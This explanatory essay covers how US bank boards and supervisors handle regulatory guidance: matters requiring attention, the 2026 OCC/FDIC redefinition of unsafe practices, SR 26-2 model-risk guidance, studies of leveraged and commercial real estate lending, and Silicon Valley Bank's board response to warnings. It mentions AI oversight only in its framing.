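# Why corporate boards discount regulator guidance, and what that implies for AI oversight

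## What is supervisory guidance, and what does a board owe it?

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's written statement of what it considers sound practice, and is not itself legally binding. Banking has the longest record of it, with guidance on how a lender should check its statistical models, how much cash it should be able to raise in a bad week, and how often its directors should hear from the chief risk officer. Each company's board of directors, which shareholders elect to oversee the executives, decides how seriously to take the guidance.

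Some critics hold that directors ignore supervisory guidance because nothing happens to companies that do. Many bankers complain instead that boards treat every examiner's suggestion as a command. How boards respond to guidance now matters beyond banking, because in September 2026 the developers of the most capable AI systems accepted a voluntary commitment to board-level oversight.

American banks answer to several supervisors, which are public authorities that write rules for banks and examine them individually, mostly in private. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises the state banks that have joined and the holding companies that own most large banks. States also examine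 the banks they charter.

### The ladder of supervisory pressure

A regulation has the "force and effect of law", a phrase the Federal Reserve quoted in the Federal Register (2021) when distinguishing regulations from guidance. Guidance is only a statement of policy, which an agency can issue and withdraw by letter.

An examiner who notices a minor weakness during a bank examination can make a supervisory observation, an informal remark that the bank is free to leave alone. For a more serious problem, the examiner issues a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that tells the bank to correct it. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent grade, the matter requiring immediate attention. Under its 2013 instructions to examiners, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, each finding uses standard language saying that the board "is required to"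 do something, and gives a deadline. The board must reply in writing with its plan. Examiners then check the correction themselves or rely on the bank's internal auditors to do so. If the bank is slow to act, examiners can raise the MRA to the immediate grade or consult the agency's enforcement lawyers.

The next step is an informal agreement, typically a memorandum of understanding in which the directors promise to make specified repairs. After that is the enforcement order. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the agencies order a bank to cease and desist from a practice, and they can issue a temporary order before proceedings finish if the bank is at risk of insolvency. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance. Money penalties are the highest step. For a reckless unsafe practice that forms part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or enriches the offender,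 the statute sets a ceiling of $25,000 a day before inflation adjustments. It allows more where someone knowingly engages in the practice and causes a substantial loss. Supervisors can skip steps and respond to a severe or fraudulent problem with an enforcement order right away.

| Rung | Does it bind in law? | Who sees it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory guidance | No | Everyone |
| Supervisory observation | No, and the bank need not respond | Management; the board only if someone tells it |
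| MRA | The supervisor demands correction, but no penalty attaches to the bare failure to comply | The board, management and the supervisor |
| Informal agreement | No court will enforce it | The board, management and the supervisor |
| Enforcement order | Yes | Normally the public |
| Money penalty | Yes | Normally the public |

Matters requiring attention (MRAs) are hard to classify. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) described them as "examiner directives", while a bank-side reading treats them as unenforceable guidance with a sterner title. The OCC and FDIC wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that a bank must take corrective action in response to an MRA, but that failure to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the usual ground for an enforcement order. An agency that wants to punish a bank for ignoring an MRA therefore has to prove more than the bank's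 failure to act. The agencies trace the power to issue MRAs to their general authority to examine banks. OCC examiners were already writing up "matters requiring attention" in 1951, fifteen years before Congress gave the agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders.

Banks still comply, partly because supervisors can escalate and partly because of ratings. Supervisors grade each bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. If the grade for management is poor, the parent company can lose its "well managed" status, which it needs for some activities and for faster approvals. The law firm Crowell makes this point in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) and adds that examiners may consider even supervisory observations, which require no action, when they set the grade.

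Almost all of this is hidden from the public. A report of examination remains the agency's property, and a bank may not show it to shareholders or journalists without permission. MRAs are not public and carry no fines, while enforcement orders are public and generally carry fines, as Banking Dive explains. Outsiders usually see findings short of an enforcement order only after a disaster. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's financial regulator, CDFPI (2022), sent Silicon Valley Bank a restricted letter about its governance and risk management. The public saw it in April 2023, a month after the bank failed. Studies of how boards respond to supervisors therefore rely largely on failures and penalties, which are an unrepresentative sample.

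### The promise not to enforce guidance

Banks had long objected that examiners enforced guidance as if it were law. On September 11, 2018, the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and the two agencies that supervise credit unions and consumer finance responded with a joint statement that guidance lacks the force of law and that they would not take enforcement action over departures from it. The agencies turned the statement into regulations in 2021. The Federal Reserve was last, with a version published in the Federal Register (2021) that took effect on May 10.

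The key sentence forbids examiners from issuing an MRA, and the Federal Reserve from issuing an enforcement order, for "non-compliance" with guidance. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, bankregblog's *Assorted Thoughts on SVB* discussed that sentence alongside older guidance that had encouraged banks to build robust stress scenarios and adjust them as conditions changed. The post did not assume that following the guidance would have saved the bank, but suggested that the failure might reopen the argument over what guidance is for.

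The promise is also narrower than it appears. An examiner may not write that a bank has violated guidance, but may write that a practice is imprudent and cite guidance as an example of prudent practice. Because guidance records what supervisors consider prudent, a determined examiner can often reach the same MRA this way. How much the 2018 and 2021 texts protect a bank therefore depends on how hard it is to establish imprudence, and the OCC and FDIC changed how hard that is in 2026.

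### The OCC and FDIC rule of November 2026

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". Courts instead used a definition that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave during the hearings on the 1966 act. He described it as conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage if it continued. The joint rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 is the first to define the term by regulation.

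A bank's conduct must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Second, it must have already done material harm to the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to do such harm or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. Financial condition here covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Harm to the bank's reputation alone does not count, but a weakness in computer security can if it is likely to cause financial harm.

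The first part of the test is the same for an MRA, but the second is easier to meet. Examiners need only show that the harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or self-dealing by insiders. Anything weaker becomes a supervisory observation, and examiners may not raise an observation to an MRA just because the bank has ignored it, even repeatedly. The agencies refused to define "likely" by a percentage, "material" by a dollar amount or "generally accepted standards" by a list. They left those terms to examiners' judgment, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning", with a lower threshold of harm for riskier banks.

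The agencies received thirty-six comments. The opponents' most serious complaint was about timing. The new definition requires likely consequences, where Horne required only possible ones, so several commenters argued that supervisors would step in too late. A rare catastrophe might never qualify as likely. The agencies replied that the lower test for MRAs lets examiners act earlier, and offered Silicon Valley Bank as their example. Throughout 2022, an examiner could have called a steep rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and written an MRA about the bank's exposure to it. The example shows that the new test would have permitted the finding, but not that an examiner who must now tie each finding to financial harm would have made it in time.

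Other commenters defended findings about policies, procedures and documentation, arguing that weak controls show up before losses do. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience, relying on that experience rather than on data. Commenters also feared that a bank might raise its earnings by weakening its controls, or that a large bank might spread danger through the financial system without suffering much itself. The agencies answered the second concern by saying that systemic risk was outside the scope of the rule.

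Supporters of the narrower test complained that a high share of findings concerned nonfinancial matters, and that MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private dealings with individual banks. The House testimony on Silicon Valley Bank partly supports them, since it criticized examiners for MRAs that were neither ranked by importance nor focused on the risks that caused the bank to fail. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year from receiving fewer MRAs. It also acknowledged that a narrower test could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank failure, though it judged this unlikely.

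The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted a similar position by internal memorandum. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told examiners to reserve MRAs based on safety and soundness for deficiencies with "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, and enforcement orders over unsafe practices for an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". Randall Guynn directs the Federal Reserve's supervision division and Julie Williams is its acting deputy. Their memorandum replaced one less than six months old, which illustrates how quickly supervisors can change course when they act by guidance. To change their rule, the OCC and FDIC would normally have to propose a new regulation and take comments.

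### Who hears about a finding

For directors, the practical question is which of these communications reach the board. In 2013 the Federal Reserve abolished supervisory observations so that boards would focus on real deficiencies, and told examiners to write an MRA whenever they expected the bank to act. Boards found this burdensome. Guidance and orders had blurred the line between directing a bank and running it, and in 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed separating what it expected of boards from what it expected of senior management (Federal Register, 2017).

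The Federal Reserve (2021) acted on the proposal in February 2021, revising twelve of the 27 guidance letters it had reviewed, retiring nine and leaving six alone. The package did not redirect most examination findings from the board to management. Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021), a law firm's note written a week later, listed the process for communicating findings among the matters still under consideration. The 2013 instructions stayed in place, and when the San Francisco supervisors wrote to Silicon Valley Bank in May 2022, they addressed the letter to the "Members of the Board".

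A 2026 change does reduce the supervisory material that reaches boards. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, nobody is expected to show an observation to the directors, and Crowell predicts that most findings will now be observations. The Federal Reserve is also bringing observations back. Since February 2026 it has been reviewing its open safety-and-soundness MRAs, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and says it will close or downgrade those that do not fit its new standards.

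The FDIC has meanwhile dropped its old label, "matters requiring board attention". A commenter asked it to keep the name, arguing that the OCC's plain MRAs were unenforceable guidance. The FDIC declined, because banks must act on an MRA under either name. According to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*, the FDIC has reviewed its outstanding findings and will tell each bank which ones become MRAs and which ones lapse. Despite the name change, the agencies still describe an MRA as a concern serious enough that it must be presented to the directors.

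### What a board does, and what its directors owe

Most directors of a large company are part-timers with careers elsewhere. They choose the chief executive, set executive pay, approve the strategy and, in a bank, approve the "risk appetite", meaning how much and what kinds of risk the firm will take. They do not run the business. Almost everything they know about it comes from papers drafted by the executives they are supposed to check.

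Much of the Federal Reserve's 2021 *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, which covers holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, is about how directors can depend less on management for information. Under the guidance, good directors tell management what information they want and send it back when it falls short. They help set the agenda, talk to staff below the chief executive's immediate circle and meet the supervisors. The chief risk officer has direct access to the board's risk committee. Examiners' findings also make directors less dependent on management, because they are among the few assessments of the company that management did not write.

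State corporate law, which for most large American companies means Delaware law, sets what directors owe the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires directors to be informed and reasonably diligent. Delaware courts find a breach only for gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The classic example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting after a twenty-minute oral presentation. Most large companies have since adopted exculpation clauses in their charters, which free directors from paying damages for breaches of this duty.

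The duty of oversight requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports risk to them, and to respond when it brings a warning. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after the 1996 Delaware case that set it out. Because the test is good faith, directors can pass with a clumsy reporting system, but can fail if they have none or knowingly ignore a red flag. Exculpation does not protect directors who breach this duty. Crowell reminds banks that the duty exists independently of anything a supervisor requires, so directors may still need to hear about an observation even if the 2026 rule does not require it to go to the board.

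The business judgment rule, by contrast, protects directors. Courts presume that directors decided honestly and on an informed basis, and don't second-guess a choice merely because it turned out badly. The rule usually protects a board that reads a piece of guidance, discusses it and rejects it for stated reasons, but not a board that never discussed the guidance, because that board made no decision. In line with this, Crowell advises banks to keep tracking observations, record whether they chose to fix each one, adapt the fix or accept the risk, and give the directors a periodic summary. It also advises banks to word the summary with care, since opposing lawyers may one day obtain it.

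## Does guidance change what banks do?

Economists cannot observe directors reading supervisory guidance, but they can measure what a bank lends afterwards. Two pieces of US guidance are useful for this because each included specific figures and put more pressure on some lenders than on others. The 2006 guidance covered commercial real estate loans, and the 2013 guidance covered loans to companies that already had heavy debts.

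### Leveraged lending

A leveraged loan is a large loan to a company whose debts are high relative to its cash flow, often to pay for a takeover or buyout. Banks arrange many of these loans to sell to other investors. After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors thought the market had become too aggressive. Elliot Ganz of the Loan Syndications and Trading Association, the market's trade group, told SFNet, a lenders' association, that the supervisors cared about the loans banks made to sell as well as those they kept.

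In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued joint guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies. They wrote that debt above six times a borrower's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization would raise concerns in most industries. If a borrower could repay half its total debt within five to seven years, supervisors would treat that as evidence that it could carry the loan, though neither figure was a limit.

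*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, by Kim, Plosser and Santos, compares how this guidance affected large, closely supervised banks, other banks, and nonbanks, which are lenders that take no deposits and have no bank supervisor. The March 2013 text did little by itself. Banks changed their lending only after the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions on November 7, 2014, some twenty months later, and those that did were mainly the large, closely supervised ones.

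Much of the lending then moved to nonbanks. Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the shift did not obviously make the loans worse. They did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending. Some of the risk that supervisors had pushed out of the banks may therefore have returned through loans to nonbanks. In a plain-language summary, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, they warned that policies aimed at the whole banking system are more likely than others to have unintended consequences of this kind.

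A comparison over time cannot separate the effect of the published answers from that of whatever examiners were telling the same banks in private. It also does not show why the original guidance failed. Boards may have discounted it, or lending staff may not have known which loans it covered. The banks responded once the guidance was clarified, which fits the second explanation. But the clarification also signaled that the supervisors were serious, so the timing fits the first explanation just as well.

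Senator Pat Toomey later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them by enacting a joint resolution. The agencies had not sent the guidance. They argued that it only explained how they would use their discretion, set no binding standard and was not final. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), GAO agreed that the guidance was a general statement of policy that set no "binding norm", but ruled against the agencies because the Act's definition of a rule covers policy statements whether or not they bind anyone. The decision is therefore weak support for the view that the guidance was really binding. Its practical effect was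 to show that the agencies should have sent the guidance to Congress.

They never took that step, and the OCC and FDIC withdrew the guidance on December 5, 2025. In a joint release, the OCC (2025) and FDIC called it overly restrictive and said it had unintentionally covered loans to financially strong companies. They also blamed it for a significant shift in market share from banks to nonbanks. They replaced it with eight general principles that let each bank define leveraged loans for itself, and they promised to take public comments on any further guidance. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its version when Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) appeared that month, and the law firm considered it unclear whether that version had any legal effect.

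Politicians and regulators have since drawn opposite lessons from the shift. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pointed to the trillion-dollar market in private credit, meaning loans by investment firms, as a sign that supervisors overburdened the banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, noted that some of these firms have large debts and deep connections to banks, according to Banking Dive. The study by Kim and colleagues partly supports both views, since lending did leave the banks and the nonbanks did rely on banks for funding. But it covers only one kind of loan, so it cannot show that guidance created the whole private credit market.

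### Commercial real estate

The 2006 guidance produced a much quicker response. In the early 2000s small and medium-sized banks had lent heavily on offices, shops, apartment blocks and building land, and supervisors remembered that banks with many such loans had failed in earlier property slumps. They published a draft in January 2006. Every bank that made these loans was to have an overall strategy for them, with minimum standards for each loan, a limit on the total that the bank set itself, and stress tests.

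The draft also contained two ratios, which was very rare in guidance. If a bank's commercial real estate loans exceeded 300 percent of its capital, or its construction and land loans exceeded 100 percent, it could expect closer examination and perhaps a higher capital requirement. Many banks replied that they had exceeded these ratios for years without significant losses. In the final version, issued in December 2006, the agencies narrowed the 300 percent test to banks whose commercial real estate portfolios had also grown by more than half in three years. That exempted only about one in six of the banks above 300 percent. The agencies also stressed that the ratios were not limits on lending.

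In *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, Federal Reserve economists Bassett and Marsh (2014) compared growth in commercial real estate lending at banks above and below the 300 percent line, before and after the guidance. They used banks' quarterly reports from 1991 to 2011, and their main estimate covers 2,837 banks. They adjusted for each bank's bad loans and finances, the economies of the states where it had branches, and the growth and losses of its local competitors.

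After the guidance became final, lending at banks above the line grew nearly 1.25 percentage points a quarter more slowly than it had at highly concentrated banks before, or between four and five points a year. Bassett and Marsh also report a gap of more than eight points a year between banks above and below the line after 2006, but part of that gap already existed before the guidance, so the smaller figure is the better estimate of the guidance's effect.

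Banks far above the threshold began to shrink their portfolios as soon as the draft guidance came out, and doubled the pace once it was final. Banks just above the threshold waited for the final version. Bassett and Marsh suggest that these banks had only a small adjustment to make and hoped lobbying would raise the threshold. If so, their managers had studied the guidance closely enough to work out how long they could delay the adjustment.

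The obvious problem with the study is that the financial crisis began soon after the final text, and a bank with many property loans would have cut back in 2008 whatever its supervisor had written. Bassett and Marsh answer that highly concentrated banks did not shift their lending in this way during and after the 2001 recession. They also show that loan growth rose steadily with concentration in 1999, but dropped noticeably just above the 300 percent line in 2006. However, their economic controls are for whole states, while property markets are local, and their period after the final text, 2007 to 2011, includes the crisis. The slowdown during 2006 was smaller, at about 0.6 points a quarter, but it is cleaner evidence because it came before the crash. For construction loans, the effect appears only in 2006, when growth at banks over that line fell by about 2.5 points a quarter more than at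 other banks. The difference later disappeared, perhaps because the market fell so fast that every lender cut back.

The guidance was meant to improve how banks managed property lending, but the study measures how much they lent. Banks clearly responded to the ratio, and they had reason to. GAO reported in 2011 that examiners had often treated the ratios as strict caps and sometimes miscalculated them. After the guidance, banks above the threshold also made fewer loans to businesses and expanded their lending to households faster than before, just as the housing market turned. A supervisor who wanted better risk management might not have wanted this shift.

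The share of banks above the 300 percent line fell from 14 percent at the end of 2005 to 8 percent at the end of 2011. This drop is not clear evidence of compliance, because more than a third of the banks above the line in 2005 had failed or merged by the end of 2011. Most of the survivors that got below it both raised capital and cut their property loans. An earlier paper by regulators' staff, *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance*, by Friend, Glenos and Nichols, found that many highly concentrated banks failed in the crisis. Supervisors had warned of this danger about a year before the crisis began.

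### The effect of closer supervision

Both studies measure a text and the examiners behind it together. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) measures examiners' attention alone. Examiners spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. The Federal Reserve divides its supervision among twelve districts, and its records of examiners' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and rating. A bank that ranks near the top of a district with few large banks therefore gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with many. To avoid the misleading comparison, the three New York Fed economists matched pairs of this kind and compared how they fared.

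Banks that received more attention from examiners had bad-loan ratios roughly 15 to 25 percent lower than their matches, and the benefit was greater in downturns. A 20 percent increase in examiners' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility. The economists calculated that this lowered the risk of default as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would have. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

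The design works only if a bank's rank in its district has no link to its performance except through supervision. A bank that dominates its region may face weaker competition, which could make it safer regardless of supervision, and the economists concede that they cannot rule this out. They also cannot observe how good the supervision was or which part of it worked. Their preferred explanation is that examiners strengthen the bank's own risk managers against colleagues who want to take more risk. If so, guidance may work partly by giving those managers something to cite in internal arguments, but the study does not test this.

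Other researchers have found similar results using different methods. Rezende and Wu, whom Hirtle and colleagues cite, found that banks due for more frequent examinations made higher profits and lost less on loans. Studies of supervisory office closures found that banks took more risk and earned less once their examiners were farther away. Delis and co-authors found that bank risk fell after public enforcement orders, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog.

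Two recent studies look at examiners' judgments directly. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers banks on the way to failure, and *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) looks at how much examiners know that is not already in public data. According to *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a Columbia University conference that sums up both studies, supervisors usually spotted troubled banks before they failed. Examinations made banks recognize losses sooner, and enforcement orders restrained their payouts and risk-taking. Stricter supervision closed more failing banks and closed them faster, which saved the deposit insurance fund money but reduced credit.

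Beyhaghi and colleagues separated what examiners learned in private from what anyone could read in a bank's accounts. They found that examiners do add information, and add more when they work on site or nearby. Tougher examiners also changed how much risk banks took and how fast they grew. They also found that supervisors' tone shifts over the economic cycle, so supervisors may interpret the same guidance differently for a board in a boom than in a slump.

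All of this evidence comes from before the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, a change reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). It also concerns examinations and orders, which guidance only informs. The evidence supports the view that examiners change what banks do, but it doesn't show whether guidance has the same effect without an examiner.

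### The complaint that guidance is binding in practice

Bankers and their trade groups have long argued that banks have to treat guidance as binding whatever its legal status, because the examiner who reads it also grades the bank and can hold up its plans. Federal Reserve economists largely agree. Bassett and Marsh write that departing from guidance can lead supervisors to get involved in a bank's own decisions, and Hirtle and colleagues write that a bank that is slow to fix a problem examiners have found may face limits on its growth, dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions. A board with a merger pending therefore has good reason to comply even when it thinks the examiner is wrong.

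Bankers' best evidence that guidance is binding in practice comes from commercial real estate. Supervisors had promised that the ratios were not caps, banks feared that examiners would use them as caps, and GAO found that examiners often did. Leveraged lending is weaker evidence, because the largest banks did not change course in 2013, as they would have if guidance alone had been binding.

The complaint also implies that the ratings behind guidance depend partly on discretion, and some evidence supports this. Hirtle and colleagues cite research that found persistent differences between federal and state supervisors' ratings, and a separate study in which banks that changed supervisor typically received a better rating from the new one. According to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026), the Federal Reserve reported in June 2026 that it considered roughly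 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Fed had revised its rating system in the meantime, which probably explains more of the rise than better management does. Whatever the cause, banks with comfortable ratings have less reason to fear an examiner's disapproval.

Secrecy makes the argument hard to settle. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Tahyar (2025) accepted that recent examination reports on existing banks must stay confidential but proposed releasing reports more than about 35 years old. She said supervisors have destroyed some old reports, which prevents research into whether supervision works. Most of the researchers who can see inside the process work for a supervisor. Bassett, Marsh, Hirtle, Kovner, Plosser, Kim and Santos were all on the Federal Reserve's staff when they wrote. They published some results that embarrassed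 the Fed, such as the migration of leveraged loans, but outsiders cannot easily check the favorable ones.

### Model risk guidance, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The guidance on model risk is the best example of guidance that became routine. Banks use statistical models to approve loans, predict losses and decide how much capital they need, and they can lose a great deal of money if a model is wrong or staff misuse it. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC issued guidance on managing this risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve), which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", in which experts independent of a model's builders criticize the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. It also made the board of directors and senior management responsible for a bank-wide framework.

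Banks built departments to do this work, and some came to treat the details as compulsory. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year and should not be interpreted that way. This suggests that either bankers or examiners had believed the annual check was mandatory, though a board could not have told which.

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new letter, SR 26-2, carries the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they wrote together. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules no longer count as models, and a bank may do little more than list and monitor the models it considers immaterial. The guidance mostly describes what sound practice involves, where a supervisor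 might once have written that a bank "should" do something. Its governance section gives the board of directors no task.

The agencies also wrote in the guidance that failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They had made a similar promise about guidance in general in 2021, but a bank can now point to it in the document itself. As with other guidance, supervisors can still act on the underlying practice, and a footnote reserves their power to do so. A bank that abolishes its validation team therefore breaks no rule, but examiners can cite the missing checks if one of its models later causes serious losses.

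Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, from the guidance. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore look to SR 26-2 for advice on an older machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but it has to work out suitable controls for a loan officers' chatbot through its own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

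No study has yet measured the effect of SR 26-2, but banks' response to it should help show whether they spent the past fifteen years validating their models because the work was worth doing or because an examiner would ask. There is some reason to think the work had value. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2016 that supervisors' expectations in the annual stress tests had led large banks to significantly improve their information and risk systems, though he was not neutral, having helped run the tests. His argument will be stronger if large banks now keep their validation teams at full strength, while quick cuts would suggest that the teams existed because guidance was compulsory, as some bankers said.

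### When banks follow guidance

Banks respond to guidance when they expect an examiner to check them against it. The 2006 property ratio came from figures that every bank already filed each quarter, so a bank above the threshold knew that its examiner could see this. The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans also contained a number, but it applied loan by loan and depended on earnings that lenders and borrowers could dispute. That probably let banks assume their own loans were fine, until the agencies' answers in 2014 left less room to do so. The banks that supervisors watched most closely then responded, as research on examiners' hours and on-site visits would lead one to expect.

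Banks also tend to comply in the least costly way. Property lenders above the ratio in the guidance could have kept lending and improved their controls, as the guidance allowed, but many lowered their ratios instead. Large banks that retreated from leveraged loans could still lend to the nonbanks that took their place. Guidance that sets a numerical threshold is therefore likely to change the ratio it measures, but supervisors have to check separately whether banks' judgment has improved.

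Guidance can change what banks do before it is final. Banks far above the threshold for property lending started shrinking in January 2006, when the guidance was only a draft and examiners had nothing to enforce. The banks did so because they expected examiners to start enforcing it soon.

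## What did bank boards do when supervisors warned them?

Banks tend to follow guidance when they expect an examiner to check, but two banks that examiners were checking closely collapsed in March 2023. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, and nine days later the Swiss government brokered UBS's takeover of its rival Credit Suisse. Supervisors had warned both banks, and official inquiries later published details that supervisors normally keep secret.

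A board that fails to act on a warning may never have heard it, may have heard it and disagreed, or may have accepted it and put off the work. Better reports to directors would help in the first case but do little in the other two.

### Silicon Valley Bank: the warnings

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the end of 2017 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as its customers raised money and deposited it. The bank put much of the cash into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, about 94 percent of its deposits were federally uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

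For most of this period supervisors were reassuring. Every year from 2017 to 2021 they rated SVB's management satisfactory and gave it the top grade for liquidity, meaning its ability to raise cash. They also issued findings on particular weaknesses, many in computer security. In February 2021 the lead examiner told management that supervisors were pursuing an enforcement action over technology. Staff dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision.

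The supervisors' tone changed once SVB passed $100 billion in assets and a larger team that specialized in big banks took over. In November 2021, sixteen months before the run on SVB, the new team issued six findings on liquidity. The examiners found that SVB's stress test, which estimated how much cash it would need if depositors left, relied on unsuitable assumptions and did not separate depositors likely to stay from those likely to leave. They also considered the bank's emergency funding plan unrealistic.

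Officials from the San Francisco Fed told the directors in January 2022 that the problems needed urgent attention. Examiners then spent the spring reviewing the board itself, discussed the results with the directors on May 23, and sent the formal letter on May 31. In it, the San Francisco Fed and CDFPI issued three matters requiring immediate attention, on the board, the risk management program and internal audit. The board's risk committee had not been meeting privately with the chief risk officer. Directors relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, although both jobs involve checking on the chief executive's team. The board also lacked people who had managed risk at a large bank. The directors had until August 31 to produce a plan for better oversight.

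### What SVB's board did

By the time the letter arrived, SVB had removed its chief risk officer. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of its size, and the chief executive told supervisors in February 2022 that he intended to replace her. She stepped down on April 29 into a mostly advisory role, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Until the bank filled the post in December, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department. Federal rules require a bank of SVB's size to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors decided not to cite the violation because the bank was searching for one.

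The directors stayed active during the vacancy. Their risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, as Meyer notes in an article on the collapse. But for eight months no single executive was responsible for telling them which risks to worry about.

The board moved more slowly on pay. Bonuses for the top executives depended on return on equity and shareholder returns. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the review, in 2021 the chief executive and chief financial officer missed their objective of building a risk program fit for a large bank, but their bonuses did not change. The chair of the board's compensation committee told supervisors that the committee knew about the weakness. The committee decided not to cut bonuses because SVB paid its executives less than its peers did, and the committee feared they would leave. After the May letter the board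 promised to tie pay to risk management, and by March 2023 it had begun approving the first steps. The bank paid its 2022 bonuses on the day it failed.

Interest rate risk did the most damage, and it was the risk the directors heard least about. SVB tracked it with two measures. The first was net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, projected about a year ahead. The second was the economic value of equity, the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, which captures losses that take years to appear. The board's statement of risk appetite set a limit only on the first measure, and only for a fall in rates. SVB seemed likely to profit from a rise in rates by that measure, but it had broken its internal limits on the second on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*,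 another chapter of the review (SVBFG is the bank's parent company), found that these breaches were reported to the board's risk committee, but found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

In April 2022 management responded to the breaches by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money at the bank for longer. When rates rise, the present value of what a bank owes on long-lasting deposits falls, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds. The new assumption therefore lowered the measured risk without the bank selling any bonds. The reviewers called the assumption unsubstantiated. Between March and July SVB also removed the hedges that would have protected it against higher rates, because it expected rates to fall. Its unrealized losses on securities rose from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later.

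Much the same happened with liquidity. SVB built a better stress test, as the November 2021 findings required, but did not act in time on the results. By the end of August 2022, the test showed that the bank was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of stress. Management raised some extra funding, but in October it also softened the test's assumptions, which cut the requirement by roughly $13 billion. The directors received their first substantial account of the shrinking deposits at a strategy meeting in November. Their papers for January and February 2023 show no sign that they were giving more thought to the restructuring that set off the run when management announced it on March 8.

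### Why supervisors took so long to escalate

| Weakness | Supervisors' first step | Next step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology controls | February 2021: they tell management to expect an enforcement action | They drop it | No action followed |
| Governance | November 2021: they consider a lower rating | August 2022: they issue it | Nine months |
| Breaches of interest-rate limits | 2020 examination: an examiner proposes an informal advisory | November 2022: they issue the first MRA, about the bank's models | About two years |
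| Board oversight, liquidity, audit and other programs | Summer 2022: they plan an informal agreement | March 10, 2023: the agreement is still a draft | More than seven months |

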